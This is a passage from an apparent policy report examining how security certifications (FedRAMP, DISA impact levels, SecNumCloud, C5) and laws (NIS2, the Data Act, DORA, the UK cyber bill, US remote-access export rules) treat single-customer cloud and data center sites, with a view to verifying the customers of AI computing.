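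A provider with one customer might notice more, because its engineers would spend all their time on that customer's site and its managers would have only that customer's bills to read. But its staff might be more reluctant to report what they noticed, because their jobs would depend on that customer.

### Whether exclusivity makes it harder to stop

Microsoft could stop the storage and AI subscriptions while leaving its other work for Israel in place. The revenue it lost was a tiny part of its total sales. The result might have been different if the same unit had been using equipment on an Israeli military base.

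If the equipment had been an Outposts rack, the contract would have allowed the provider's staff to collect it, but they would have needed the army's permission to enter the site. Work already on the rack could have continued until they got in, and in a dedicated region the customer could also have shut the provider out. The provider would have had little more than a legal claim against a government.

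A provider that runs the data center itself avoids most of these practical problems. But if the data center has only one customer, stopping service means giving up all of the site's income while still paying for the building and the chips. Under the standard terms, the customer still owes charges during a suspension, though a customer that has lost access may well refuse to pay. The provider might eventually find another customer for the machines, but would bear the costs until then.

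The customer is also in a difficult position, because it cannot quickly replace a whole data center. The provider can therefore credibly threaten to suspend service if the customer believes the provider would accept the resulting loss, which is hard to believe for a minor breach.

Dividing the site into separate accounts would make enforcement more credible. If an AI developer used one account for training, another for selling access to its models and a third for internal research, the provider could suspend the one involved in a breach and keep charging for the others. Microsoft could suspend services selectively because the ones it objected to had their own subscriptions. With a single account, the provider might have to choose between shutting down the developer's whole business and doing nothing.

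## How security certifications draw the boundary

Contracts divide the security work between provider and customer, but a customer can't easily tell whether the provider is doing its share. Governments therefore rely on certifications. An independent assessor checks a cloud service against a published list of controls (safeguards such as locks, background checks and software updates). Every agency that buys the service can then use the result.

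The authorization boundary encloses the systems that a certification assesses. An inherited control is a safeguard that a customer's system gets from something already assessed, so the customer doesn't have to assess it again. AWS tells Defense Department customers that applications on its infrastructure inherit its physical, environmental and media protection controls. An agency with a database in AWS's Virginia data centers assesses what it has added, such as the database and the list of people who may log in, but doesn't inspect the fences or the generators.

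This works because AWS's buildings are inside the boundary. When AWS installs a rack in the customer's building, some of the controls stay behind.

### An Outposts rack in an agency's basement

FedRAMP, the US program for assessing cloud services, authorized Outposts in January 2022, but AWS (2022) announced that the authorization excluded the hardware. An agency that wanted a rack could accept the hardware's risk on its own judgment or carry out a type accreditation, a review of a standard piece of equipment that can cover many copies of it. AWS still listed the service as "AWS Outposts (Software)" when it last updated its list of certified services on November 11, 2026.

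If the agency moves its database from AWS's data center in Virginia to a rack in its own basement, AWS's guards and generators no longer cover it, so the assessor has to examine the agency's. AWS's *DRHCSEC06-BP01 Restrict the number of people authorized to gain physical access* advises customers to admit electricians and cable installers only when they have work to do, and to review the access list periodically. If the building has already passed an assessment for the agency's other systems, the rack can inherit the building's controls for guards and power, which come from the customer instead of AWS.

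Disposal is partly covered. In Virginia, the agency relies on AWS to dispose of old drives. On the rack, AWS encrypts the data and treats destroying the Nitro Security Key as equivalent to destroying the data. But the agency needs a procedure for destroying the key before the rack leaves, and evidence that its staff follow it.

Responsibility for patching changes the least. In both places, AWS updates the software that runs the virtual machines, and the agency updates the operating systems inside them. The rack's firmware is harder to classify because it is software that comes with the excluded hardware.

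AWS's remote administrators work through the control plane in the parent region, which FedRAMP has assessed. A technician sent to replace a broken server is a new concern because they enter the agency's building and need an escort.

| Control | In AWS's Virginia region | On a rack in the agency's basement |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and locks | Inherited from AWS | The agency's, assessed anew or inherited from its building |
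| Power and cooling | Inherited from AWS | The agency's, assessed anew or inherited from its building |
| Disposal of data | Inherited from AWS | AWS's encryption, plus a new procedure for destroying the key |
| Patching | AWS for its software, the agency for its own | The same, with some doubt about firmware |
| Administrator access | AWS for its staff, the agency for its own | The same for remote work; the agency must control visits |

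FedRAMP does not exclude all equipment outside AWS's buildings. The same list includes Snowball Edge, a portable device that AWS ships to customers, without any note limiting the certification to software. An agency therefore has to read the entry for each product.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorizes cloud services for the Defense Department, applies similar reasoning to whole clouds. According to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), if a provider builds a copy of its authorized cloud on a military base, the department can't reuse the existing authorization as is. Assessors can draw on the earlier assessment, but they must re-examine whatever depends on the new equipment and location. They can reuse more of the earlier work for a private copy in the same commercial data center as the original, because they have already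 examined that building.

DISA authorizes specific services, not buildings, even when a building houses several providers. But if one company runs an application on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center, the relevant requirements apply to each of them, and the company that holds the contract is responsible for the whole chain. A landlord on an AI campus would be in the third company's position, since its guards and power supply protect everything else.

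### FedRAMP's exemption for a single agency

The White House created FedRAMP in 2011 with a memo to agencies' chief information officers (VanRoekel, 2011, *Original FedRAMP Memorandum*). The program applied to private clouds as well as public ones, but a footnote exempted an agency's private cloud if it was for that organization alone, was located in a federal facility, and provided no cloud services to anyone outside the organization.

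"Outside" included bureaus and other subordinate parts of the same agency, so a department that ran a cloud for its own bureaus would have lost the exemption. NIST, by contrast, accepts a cloud as private when its users are different units of one organization.

The footnote's exemption did not depend on who owned or operated the cloud. A region that Oracle ran in an agency's own building could have qualified if only that agency used it. The same region in a rented commercial data center would not have qualified unless the rented space counted as a federal facility. In both cases the agency still had to follow the general federal law on information security, so an exempt agency could skip FedRAMP's procedure but still had to do the security work.

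The White House Office of Management and Budget replaced this memo with M-24-15 on July 25, 2024. The new memo, as FedRAMP reproduces it, drops the condition about location. It excludes a system that runs on cloud infrastructure and serves only one agency's operations, provided that the system is not a shared service or does not use a shared responsibility model. The "or" means that meeting either condition is enough. Oracle and an agency would share responsibility for a dedicated region, but if Oracle did not offer that region to anyone else, the exclusion would seem to apply.

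FedRAMP's help page supports this reading, stating that the program "does not apply to private cloud deployments". Its longer guidance is more cautious. There, FedRAMP tells agencies that their particular use decides the matter and the service itself does not. They should ask:

- whether the service will handle sensitive federal information
- whether the agency will have to configure and maintain its own tenant
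- whether the service will connect to the agency's security systems, such as its login system
- whether other agencies can be expected to use the service

A use is within FedRAMP's scope if the answers to all four questions are yes, and outside it if they are all no. If the answers are mixed, FedRAMP says "it's complicated". For a dedicated region, the first three answers would probably be yes. The fourth depends on whether "the service" means this particular region, which only its customer can use, or the product, which Oracle will sell to any agency.

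FedRAMP's examples make its scope clearer than its wording does. The Department of Agriculture's cloud platform, on which other agencies build applications, is in scope because the department is responsible for the platform, the other agencies are responsible for their applications, and each agency has to approve its own use. Data.gov, the government's public catalog of datasets, is out of scope even though staff from many agencies visit it, because the General Services Administration runs the whole site and no other agency has to approve its use.

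The deciding factor is therefore how many agencies have to accept the risk. FedRAMP exists largely so that agencies can share one assessment instead of each paying for its own, which has no benefit if only one agency will ever need the assessment. The treatment of Outposts also fits this explanation, though FedRAMP may have had other reasons. It certified the software that every customer receives and left each agency to judge the hardware in its own building.

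The exemption is therefore a weak precedent for excusing a single-customer provider from duties to the public. M-24-15 gives FedRAMP the goal of protecting federal information even when the agency doesn't completely control the system, and no agency completely controls a cloud that a company runs for it. The exemption is tolerable because the agency has its own reasons to check the provider, whereas an AI developer has no comparable reason to make its provider check the developer.

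### The program in late 2026

FedRAMP replaced much of its older guidance in mid-2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the program now uses the term "certification" to avoid confusion with the separate approval an agency gives before using a system. The old Low, Moderate and High levels have become Classes B, C and D. Class A is for providers working towards one of the others.

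The rules took effect on July 4, 2026 for new certifications under 20x, the streamlined process that FedRAMP launched in 2025. They will apply to existing certifications, and to new ones under the older process, Rev5, on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027.

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) now requires providers to include within the boundary everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A provider that uses another company's service that meets this test must explain why and describe how it limits the risk. On an AI campus with a separate landlord, a rule of this kind would include the landlord's power system, because a failure there could make the customer's data unavailable.

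The program does not cover software that a company delivers for an agency to install and run, unless the two share responsibility for operating it. The supplier of an air-gapped installation that the customer's own staff run also seems to be outside the program.

Certified providers have continuing duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Every quarter they must report accepted weaknesses, major changes and incidents, and list the agencies that use the service directly. They must give 30 business days' notice before a change that could bring substantial new risks. They must make a first report of the worst incidents in a Class D system within 15 minutes, but have one business day for the mildest incidents in Class A and B systems.

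With one customer, the list of agencies would have one entry. The notices would still be useful, because a change in equipment or procedure can weaken a site's security regardless of how many customers it has.

Lawyers writing on LexBlog thought M-24-15 seemed intended to eliminate most government-only clouds by encouraging agencies to share infrastructure with private customers. Amazon plans to expand its government regions, which suggests it does not expect government-only clouds to disappear. One reason is that the Defense Department has stricter rules about sharing infrastructure.

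### Impact levels and physical separation

The Defense Department sorts cloud systems into impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, according to how sensitive the information is and how much harm a breach could do. DISA set out the following rules in its January 2025 guide.

| Level | Information | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some unclassified data of low sensitivity | Whatever FedRAMP accepts at its Moderate level |
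| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as data supporting military operations | Strong logical separation |
| 5 | Unclassified information that needs more protection, including national security systems | Physical from customers outside the federal government; logical between federal customers |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The same as level 5, on dedicated equipment in approved facilities |

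Logical separation means customers share servers and software keeps them apart. With physical separation, they use different servers, storage and networks. At level 5, the provider can put the separate equipment in the same building, because DISA disregards physical space when judging separation below level 6.

At level 4, a provider may use shared hardware if it can show that one customer can't reach another's data, networks or virtual machines, and that it would detect an attempt. It must also be able to answer a search warrant for another customer's data without releasing the department's, because police who seize a drive over one customer may also take a second customer's files.

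The same legal risk is one of DISA's reasons for greater caution at level 5. DISA also warns that attackers can exploit flaws in the software that separates virtual machines, and that the provider's administrators may have access to customers' systems. Physical separation protects well against drive seizures and these software flaws but much less against administrators, as Microsoft showed by using engineers in China to maintain its Defense Department systems.

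The guide's rules for level 5 are not fully consistent. A general paragraph permits logical separation at levels 2, 4 and 5, but the specific rule for level 5 requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government. The specific rule presumably prevails, but DISA marked it as under review. DISA has since replaced this edition several times, most recently on June 30, 2026, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026).

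DISA has also narrowed which systems belong at level 5. Before July 2025, some officials asked for level 5 as extra assurance for systems with no national security designation. Armis' *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026) explains that DISA has removed this option and now reserves level 5 for unclassified systems formally designated as national security systems, with level 4 for the rest. Armis has an interest in the change because it sells software to customers at both levels, but its account is specific. The change probably lets more systems share hardware with outside customers.

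Even a level 5 cloud can have more than one customer in the ordinary sense. DISA counts the whole Defense Department as one organization, so a "private" cloud may serve every branch of the armed forces. Federal agencies outside the department can share it too, with only software separating the tenants. State governments cannot, although they may use a level 4 cloud. The boundary depends on which customers the department trusts, and hundreds of separate teams can use a "dedicated" site.

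The newest guide focuses more on the provider's staff. As InfusionPoints quotes it, everyone at the provider with access to the systems counts as an administrator, and at levels 4, 5 and 6 they all need a background investigation. Cleaners and delivery workers without electronic access can enter under escort. On InfusionPoints' reading, an escort can't replace the investigation for someone who works on the system remotely, so an arrangement like Microsoft's digital escorts would probably not be allowed.

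### Whether a private copy is still a cloud service

DISA comes closer than FedRAMP to answering whether a provider with one customer is a cloud provider. Its guide reserves the term "cloud service" for what one organization offers to another. It classifies dedicated hardware that an organization assembles for its own use as ordinary information technology, even if the organization uses virtual machines. Under NIST's definition, by contrast, a company can run a private cloud for itself.

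DISA then distinguishes a cloud service, in which the provider dictates the technology and operating procedures, from a "managed IT cloud service", in which the customer dictates them. This is a sensible test of who is in charge, and it does not depend on the number of customers. By this test, an Outposts rack is a cloud service because AWS chooses the equipment, forbids the customer to open it and decides when to update it.

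In the guide's main example, DISA writes that a cloud can be a managed service when the department orders a copy of a company's commercial cloud and has a contractor run it on military premises. This is harder to follow, because a customer that orders a copy largely accepts the provider's technology. The example makes sense only if the department changes the copy substantially or imposes its own procedures, as the CIA did to some extent when it asked for modifications.

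The operator of an AI campus is running a managed service if the developer specifies the chips, the network and the maintenance procedures, and is a cloud provider if it installs its standard cloud for the developer to use as is. Many sites would probably be mixed, for example if the developer chose the chips but used the operator's control plane.

For the Defense Department, it matters little whether a service is labeled a commercial cloud or a managed service. A managed service falls outside the policy on commercial clouds, but DISA's assessors still apply the cloud guide's requirements and the department's general security rules. A customer verification law that covered only "cloud providers" would have no such safeguard, so the label could decide whether a company had any duty under it.

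DISA can also treat equipment in a commercial data center as "virtually on-premises", as if it stood on a military base. The equipment must serve only the Defense Department or its community, stand in a cage, a room or at least locked cabinets, and have its own management system. An automatic system must log everyone who enters and leaves, and cameras must monitor the space. These conditions give the department the kind of control it would have on its own land.

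The timing of authorization also differs for a private cloud. A provider selling space in its existing data centers needs authorization before the department awards the contract. A provider offering a private cloud in a government facility may win the contract first, since there may be nothing to assess yet, but must obtain authorization before the cloud goes into operation. Developers and operators sign contracts for AI campuses before the buildings exist, so a regulator could likewise check the customer at signing and the finished site before the machines start work.

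### SecNumCloud and C5

European schemes cover many of the same safeguards, but some also cover who owns the provider. The best-known example is SecNumCloud, which is granted by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Version 3.2, published in 2022, requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may not hold more than 24 percent of the capital or voting rights individually, or 39 percent collectively, and they may not have a veto.

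SecNumCloud also requires that suppliers from outside the EU have no technical means of obtaining the data, because ownership limits alone would not stop them from reading it. The provider must also be able to keep operating on its own.

S3NS met these conditions in December 2025, even though its software comes from Google. Google's 5 percent stake is far below the limit, and Thales controls access and updates. ANSSI's decision shows that a cloud can depend on American technology and still pass, provided a European company owns and runs it. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud could not pass in its present form, however good its encryption, because Amazon owns all of it.

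Germany's C5, a catalog of criteria from the Federal Office for Information Security, does not restrict who can own the provider. An auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report. Some reports cover only the controls' design on a given date, while others also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months. The provider must disclose where it processes data, which country's law applies, and how it handles requests from government investigators. The customer decides whether these answers are acceptable. An American provider can therefore obtain a C5 report even if it discloses there that it is subject to US law.

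C5 handles borrowed controls much as the US schemes do. A provider that rents space in another company's data center can have the auditor include that company's controls or leave them out. If it leaves them out, the customer needs a second report for the building. C5 reports also list what customers must do for the provider's controls to work, and that list would be longer for a rack in the customer's own building.

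### The dispute over a European scheme

The EU wanted a single cloud certification to replace national schemes like these. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft in December 2020, with three levels of assurance. Later drafts added sovereignty requirements to the highest level, including a European headquarters and protection from foreign law.

France supported the requirements, arguing that a cloud subject to foreign court orders can't offer the highest security. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that they would shut out the largest providers and leave customers with fewer and more expensive services. American companies also opposed them, while European companies such as Airbus and Orange wanted to keep them. A 2024 draft replaced them with a request that providers disclose where they process data and which laws apply, as in C5.

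Both sides had a point. Foreign law can compel a provider to hand over data even when its security is good, as Microsoft acknowledged in testimony to the French Senate. But customers learn less about ownership or technical quality from a certificate that combines the two, since a well-defended American cloud and a badly defended European one might both fail to qualify.

The EU had still not adopted the scheme in October 2025, when the European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The Commission wrote the framework for its own purchase of cloud services, worth up to 180 million euros, so it did not need the member states to agree. It scores a bidder on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, operations, supply chain and technology. For each objective it assigns one of five levels:

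- Level 0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- Level 1: EU law formally applies, but authorities can do little to enforce it.
- Level 2: EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but important foreign dependencies remain.
- Level 3: European companies have substantial influence, and foreign control is marginal.
- Level 4: the service is under complete European control, with no critical foreign dependency.

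A bidder has to reach a minimum level on every objective. A weighted score also helps the Commission compare the bids. This is more informative than a single pass or fail. S3NS, for instance, could score well on operations but worse on technology because it still needs Google's updates.

The level a cloud can reach does not depend on how many customers it has. A European company running one site for one customer could reach a high level, but an American company doing the same with identical machines and guards could not.

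### What the schemes ask about the customer

All these schemes mainly protect the customer from outsiders, and partly from the provider. FedRAMP's boundary rule is based on federal customers' data and does not mention the customer's purpose. The quarterly report names the agencies that use a service but need not explain their work. FedRAMP (2026) notes in passing, in a definition about sharing certification documents, that a provider may choose whom it does business with. Providers can therefore turn customers away, but this statement does not require them to investigate anyone.

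DISA comes closest to setting a rule about purpose. At levels 4 and 5, military contractors may use a cloud mainly to fulfill their government contracts, not for general company storage. A provider that admitted a contractor would need some idea of what the contractor intended to do. But under DISA's guide, government officials classify each system and approve its use, and the guide does not require the provider to monitor whether contractors keep to the permitted purpose.

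However, DISA's guide also restricts providers. They may use the department's data only as the contract allows, and may not mine its files, emails or databases for other purposes. If investigators suspect a customer of misconduct, the provider must be able to isolate that customer's data so that authorized government officials can examine it without the provider's involvement.

The French and German criteria similarly focus on the provider's security, its staff and, in different ways, its exposure to foreign law. A provider could meet them while knowing very little about why its customer wanted the machines.

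An operator of an AI campus could therefore hold every certificate described here without ever asking what its customer was training. The certificates would still be somewhat useful to a regulator. DISA requires providers to keep audit logs, and unless a contract says otherwise, providers own the records they create for billing, capacity planning and detecting malicious activity. Assessors already check how well providers protect such records. A law on AI computing could specify which records the operator must review and have the same assessors test whether it does.

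## How regulators define and treat single-customer cloud

Security certification is optional, but a company must obey any law that covers it. EU, UK and US lawmakers have defined computing services differently. An ordinary public cloud easily meets most of these definitions, but a single-customer site may meet only some.

Suppose a company owns a 100-megawatt data center and a single AI developer uses all of it. The company might be an operator, running a full cloud there with its own servers and control plane, or a landlord, supplying the building, power and cooling for servers the developer owns and runs.

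### Cloud and data center services under NIS2

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) replaced a 2016 directive as the EU's general cybersecurity law. Companies in the sectors it lists must manage security risks and report serious incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours. Prighter's copy of the list has separate entries for cloud computing providers and data center providers.

The directive defines a cloud computing service similarly to NIST. Customers must be able to administer the service on demand and reach it remotely, and it must draw on a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

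The operator provides a cloud service under NIS2 even if it never has a second customer. The directive's definition uses the word "shareable", but its preamble describes sharing among "users", with separate processing for each, and does not require them to belong to different companies. As under NIST's definition, two teams at the developer could be two users. The preamble also lists private cloud, alongside public, community and hybrid cloud, among the forms that the definition should include.

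The landlord does not provide a cloud service, because it gives nobody on-demand access to computing. NIS2 still covers it if it provides a "data centre service", which means housing, connecting and operating IT equipment together with the power distribution and cooling. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* explains in its preamble that data centers are not always part of a cloud, so the directive also needs to cover data center services that are not cloud services. A landlord that leased out an empty shell and left the tenant to install the electrical and cooling systems would probably fall outside this definition too.

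This second category makes the argument over pooling less important. If the developer used the whole site for one long training run, the operator could argue that nothing there was elastic and that it was therefore not running a cloud. But it would have little basis for arguing that it was not providing a data center service.

The preamble makes an exception for a company's in-house data center if the company owns it, operates it and uses it for itself. A bank with its own server room meets all three conditions. An AI developer does not qualify if it rents its building from investors or hires a contractor to run it.

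NIS2 regulates services that one party supplies to another, so it includes private clouds but leaves out in-house data centers, even though both can serve a single organization. Its definition of a digital service comes from an older EU law, which covers services "normally provided for remuneration". A private cloud that Oracle runs for a bank is such a service. If the bank's own technicians install similar software and charge nobody for it, the bank has a private cloud in the technical sense but does not seem to be a cloud provider under the directive.

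The exception makes sense for a bank or hospital, which has its own security duties because other people depend on it, but less sense for an AI developer. NIS2 has no category for companies that train AI models, so a developer that owned and ran a campus purely for research might have no duties under the directive, while an outside operator of the same machines would. If the developer also sold access to its models, it might itself count as a cloud provider, because the preamble's description of cloud services includes software that customers use over a network.

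The exception is also unclear for corporate groups, which often put a data center in a subsidiary that bills the parent for using it. Read literally, the exception would not apply, because the subsidiary does not run the site for its own purposes. But a regulator might reasonably decide that a group serving itself is still in-house.

NIS2 also has a size threshold, which applies to the company rather than the site. The directive generally covers medium-sized and larger businesses, according to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. The EU defines a small business as one with fewer than 50 employees and either turnover or total assets of no more than 10 million euros. A company set up to own one AI campus might employ only 30 people, but its assets and rental income would normally be far above 10 million euros.

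### Switching providers under the Data Act

The Data Act addresses the difficulty and expense of leaving a cloud provider. Since September 2025 it has required providers of "data processing services" to help customers move to a competitor or back to their own machines. It protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, so a French AI developer that rented a campus in Texas could benefit.

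The Act's definition closely follows NIST's, including the description of a "shared pool" of computing resources. *Data processing service*, a glossary entry by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that the provider must supply the service to a customer, so a company that runs a cloud only for itself has no duties under the Act. The Act also does not cover services such as music streaming, where people use only a function that data processing makes possible.

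"Shared" is stronger than NIS2's "shareable", so the operator of a single-customer site could argue that it shares nothing. The preamble weakens this argument by again describing a pool that multiple users share. The Act also has a special rule for services built for one customer, which would have little purpose if the Act did not cover such services.

The special rule is in Article 31. According to Prighter's *Switching between data processing services*, a service qualifies if the provider has custom-built most of its main features for one customer's needs or developed all its components for that customer. In either case, the provider must not offer the service "at broad commercial scale" through its catalog.

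A provider that qualifies still has some duties, as the Bundesnetzagentur emphasizes.

| Duty to the customer | Ordinary service | Custom-built service |
|---|---|---|
| Let the customer start leaving with at most two months' notice | Yes | Yes |
| Hand over the customer's data and cooperate with the move | Yes | Yes |
| Help the customer get equivalent results from a competitor's infrastructure | Yes | No |
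| Stop charging for the move from January 2027 | Yes | No |
| Follow EU standards that make services compatible | Yes, except for basic infrastructure | No |

The relief therefore depends on customization, not exclusivity. Oracle advertises its dedicated region as offering the same services as its public cloud, and AWS sells Outposts through its website. Neither product seems to qualify, even when only one customer uses the equipment. Oracle might have a better argument for a region it had heavily customized for an intelligence agency.

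An AI campus is harder to classify because a developer may choose the chips, network and cooling system but use the operator's standard control plane. Whether most of the "main features" are custom-built then depends on how a court counts them, since the control plane might be one feature among many or most of what the customer is paying for.

The exemption makes practical sense because a provider can hardly help a customer reproduce a one-off system at a competitor that has never built anything like it. Recital 98, which DATUREX reproduces, requires the provider to tell customers before they sign which duties will not apply. A large AI developer can use this information to negotiate its own terms for leaving. A provider that later sells the same design widely loses the exemption.

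The Act's ban on switching charges does not cover penalties for ending a contract early, so the two-month limit on notice does not necessarily prevent providers from getting the long commitments they want before they build for one customer. A developer that left a five-year contract after one year could still owe the operator a large sum. The right to leave would be most useful to a developer that wanted its models and data back quickly and could afford the penalty.

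In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Osborne Clarke's *Data Act* (2025) shows how the Act would read with the amendments. Providers would get wider relief for services they had adapted to a customer's needs under contracts signed by September 12, 2025. The relief would not cover basic infrastructure such as rented servers, so it would do little for the operator of an AI campus. The official online version of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has no note of an amendment, which suggests that the proposal has not become law.

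### Financial firms and their outside suppliers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. Lawmakers wrote it because a failure at a technology supplier can stop a bank from making payments. Its main test is whether the firm relies on someone else for a technology service.

DORA's definition of a technology service does not require a shared pool of resources. It covers digital and data services provided continuously to "one or more internal or external users", so a service with a single user qualifies, and it includes hardware provided as a service. A bank therefore has a technology supplier under DORA whether it uses an Outposts rack on its premises, a dedicated region or an ordinary public cloud account.

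Most of the resulting duties fall on the bank. It must keep a register of its suppliers, and its contracts with them must cover certain terms, including where the supplier will process data and when the bank can terminate. If the service supports a critical function, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving without disrupting its business. A bank that hired a company to run a whole data center would have to obtain these rights even if it were the only customer there.

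Other companies in the bank's own group can also count as suppliers, since a bank may have no more control over a sister company's computers than over an outsider's. This rule is stricter than the in-house exception in NIS2.

European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. They consider how many financial firms depend on the supplier, how important those firms are, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Equinix, which mainly rents out data center space. A supplier whose only customer is a small bank would still have the contractual duties but would not be a realistic candidate for direct oversight.

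Financial supervisors watch widely used suppliers more closely because they worry that one failure could harm many banks at once. Considering the number of customers is sensible for that purpose, but it would not justify lighter oversight of a company that serves one AI developer, since the risk from a powerful model does not depend on how many other tenants share the building.

DORA is also a limited precedent for customer verification because, like the security certifications, it is about checking the provider and not the customer.

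### The UK's thresholds of 1 and 10 megawatts

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the country's 2018 cybersecurity regulations, which already cover cloud services, to data centers. The new duties would include registering with the communications regulator Ofcom, taking suitable security measures and reporting significant incidents.

TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the general size threshold for data centers as 1 megawatt of rated IT load, which is the electrical power that the installed computing equipment can draw in normal operation. The threshold is 10 megawatts for "enterprise" data centers, which operate exclusively for their owner's IT needs.

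Both thresholds are low by AI standards. It would take dozens of Outposts racks to reach 1 megawatt, so a typical customer's rack would fall far short of making a hospital's server room a regulated data center. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site would be ten times the higher threshold, so an AI developer could not avoid the law by owning its campus, though it might avoid NIS2 that way.

The difference between the thresholds matters only for sites between 1 and 10 megawatts. A bank that owned and ran a 5-megawatt data center for itself would be exempt. If an outside company owned an identical site and ran it only for the bank, the 1-megawatt threshold would apply, because the higher threshold is for sites that serve their owner's needs, not those that serve a single outside customer.

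This seems somewhat arbitrary, since a failure would harm the same bank in both cases. Lawmakers may have assumed that owners have enough reason to protect their own sites, while a company renting space to others may be tempted to underspend on protecting its tenants. The higher threshold also spares many ordinary businesses from registering their server rooms. Neither reason applies to large sites, which may be why the bill's exemption has an upper limit.

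The bill covers the physical structure and its supporting power, cooling and security systems. It would apply to companies that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are based, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It also covers medium-sized and large managed service providers, which look after other organizations' IT systems. A contractor that neither owned the building nor sold cloud services might therefore have duties if it maintained the developer's servers. Regulators could also designate suppliers as critical.

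Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, written while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Commons, expected it to become law later in 2026. The duties would start only after ministers made further regulations and the government produced codes of practice. CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* expected a consultation on these details in summer or autumn 2026. Operators would therefore have time to prepare after the bill passed, and some details could still change.

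### Shipping a rack and renting one remotely

Unlike the European and British laws, US export controls are meant to keep certain technology away from certain users, so the customer's identity is central to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them.

Since November 2023, an American provider has needed a license to ship a rack of advanced AI chips to a customer's office in Dubai if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed this headquarters test in May 2026, after its decision not to enforce a broader set of chip rules had left some doubt. "D:5" is the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

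Moving controlled hardware out of the United States is an export even if the provider keeps ownership of the rack and calls the arrangement a cloud service.

Alternatively, the provider could keep the rack in its own data center in Dubai and let the same customer use it over the internet. BIS said in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider could therefore rent out the rack without the license it would have needed to ship it to the customer.

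The customer would get almost the same computing power whether the chips were in its own building or it used them remotely, but there was some reason to treat the two cases differently. A customer with the chips in its own building can keep using them after a dispute, take them apart or pass them on, whereas a provider can cut off a remote user. That ability helps only if the provider has a reason to use it, and BIS's old position gave it none. Under that position, Chinese companies could remotely train models on American chips that they were not allowed to import.

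### Chinese customers and the rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed much of this difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the change a logical extension of the controls on shipments. A supplier now also needs a license if it knows that its chips will remotely provide significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country. The bureau will decide each application on its merits.

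"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. With their servers, they would draw around a megawatt, so the 100-megawatt site could exceed the threshold many times over.

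Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold can apply to a single data center or to several linked ones. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay below the threshold simply by spreading one Chinese customer's work across several linked data centers.

Regulators might treat isolated sites differently. Oracle, for example, keeps its dedicated regions unconnected to its public ones. A provider that runs several small isolated regions for one customer could argue that each is below the threshold. The customer would lose much of the benefit, because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. The customer could still use the sites for separate smaller jobs.

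Morrison Foerster also advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Some providers may create dedicated sites because of the rule. Separation could make it easier to calculate how much they supply to these customers, but they would still need a license above the threshold.

The rule also covers changes after the chips have arrived. If a data center in Dubai first serves a local bank and later switches to a Chinese AI company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license, even if they were not involved in the original export. The chips have not moved, but export law treats a change in how someone uses an item abroad as a kind of transfer.

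Data centers that were already supplying significant computing to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. Those restrictions would seriously threaten a company that needs new American chips every few years, but would matter less to one that plans to sell its site or run its existing chips until they wear out. BIS's rule also includes statements about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements "contestable".

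This is, in effect, a customer verification rule. BIS requires data center companies to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The requirement applies whether the company calls itself a cloud provider, a landlord or a contractor, and however many customers it has. Avoiding the question does not protect a company, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

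An operator can easily check a single tenant's parent company, but the rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and indirect access is harder to check. If a Singaporean company rented the entire 100-megawatt site and let a Chinese developer use half of it, the operator would have one customer with no Chinese owner and might still need a license. To find out, it would need the right to ask its tenant for the names of the tenant's own customers, or usage records that revealed them.

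How the rule applies is less clear when the tenant sells access to a finished AI model. A Chinese company that sends millions of questions to a chatbot uses a great deal of computing, but it cannot run its own software on the chips. BIS says it is concerned about the training or running of advanced models, which could include this use. But the rule controls access to computing power, and the chatbot's owner could argue that it supplies answers rather than computing power.

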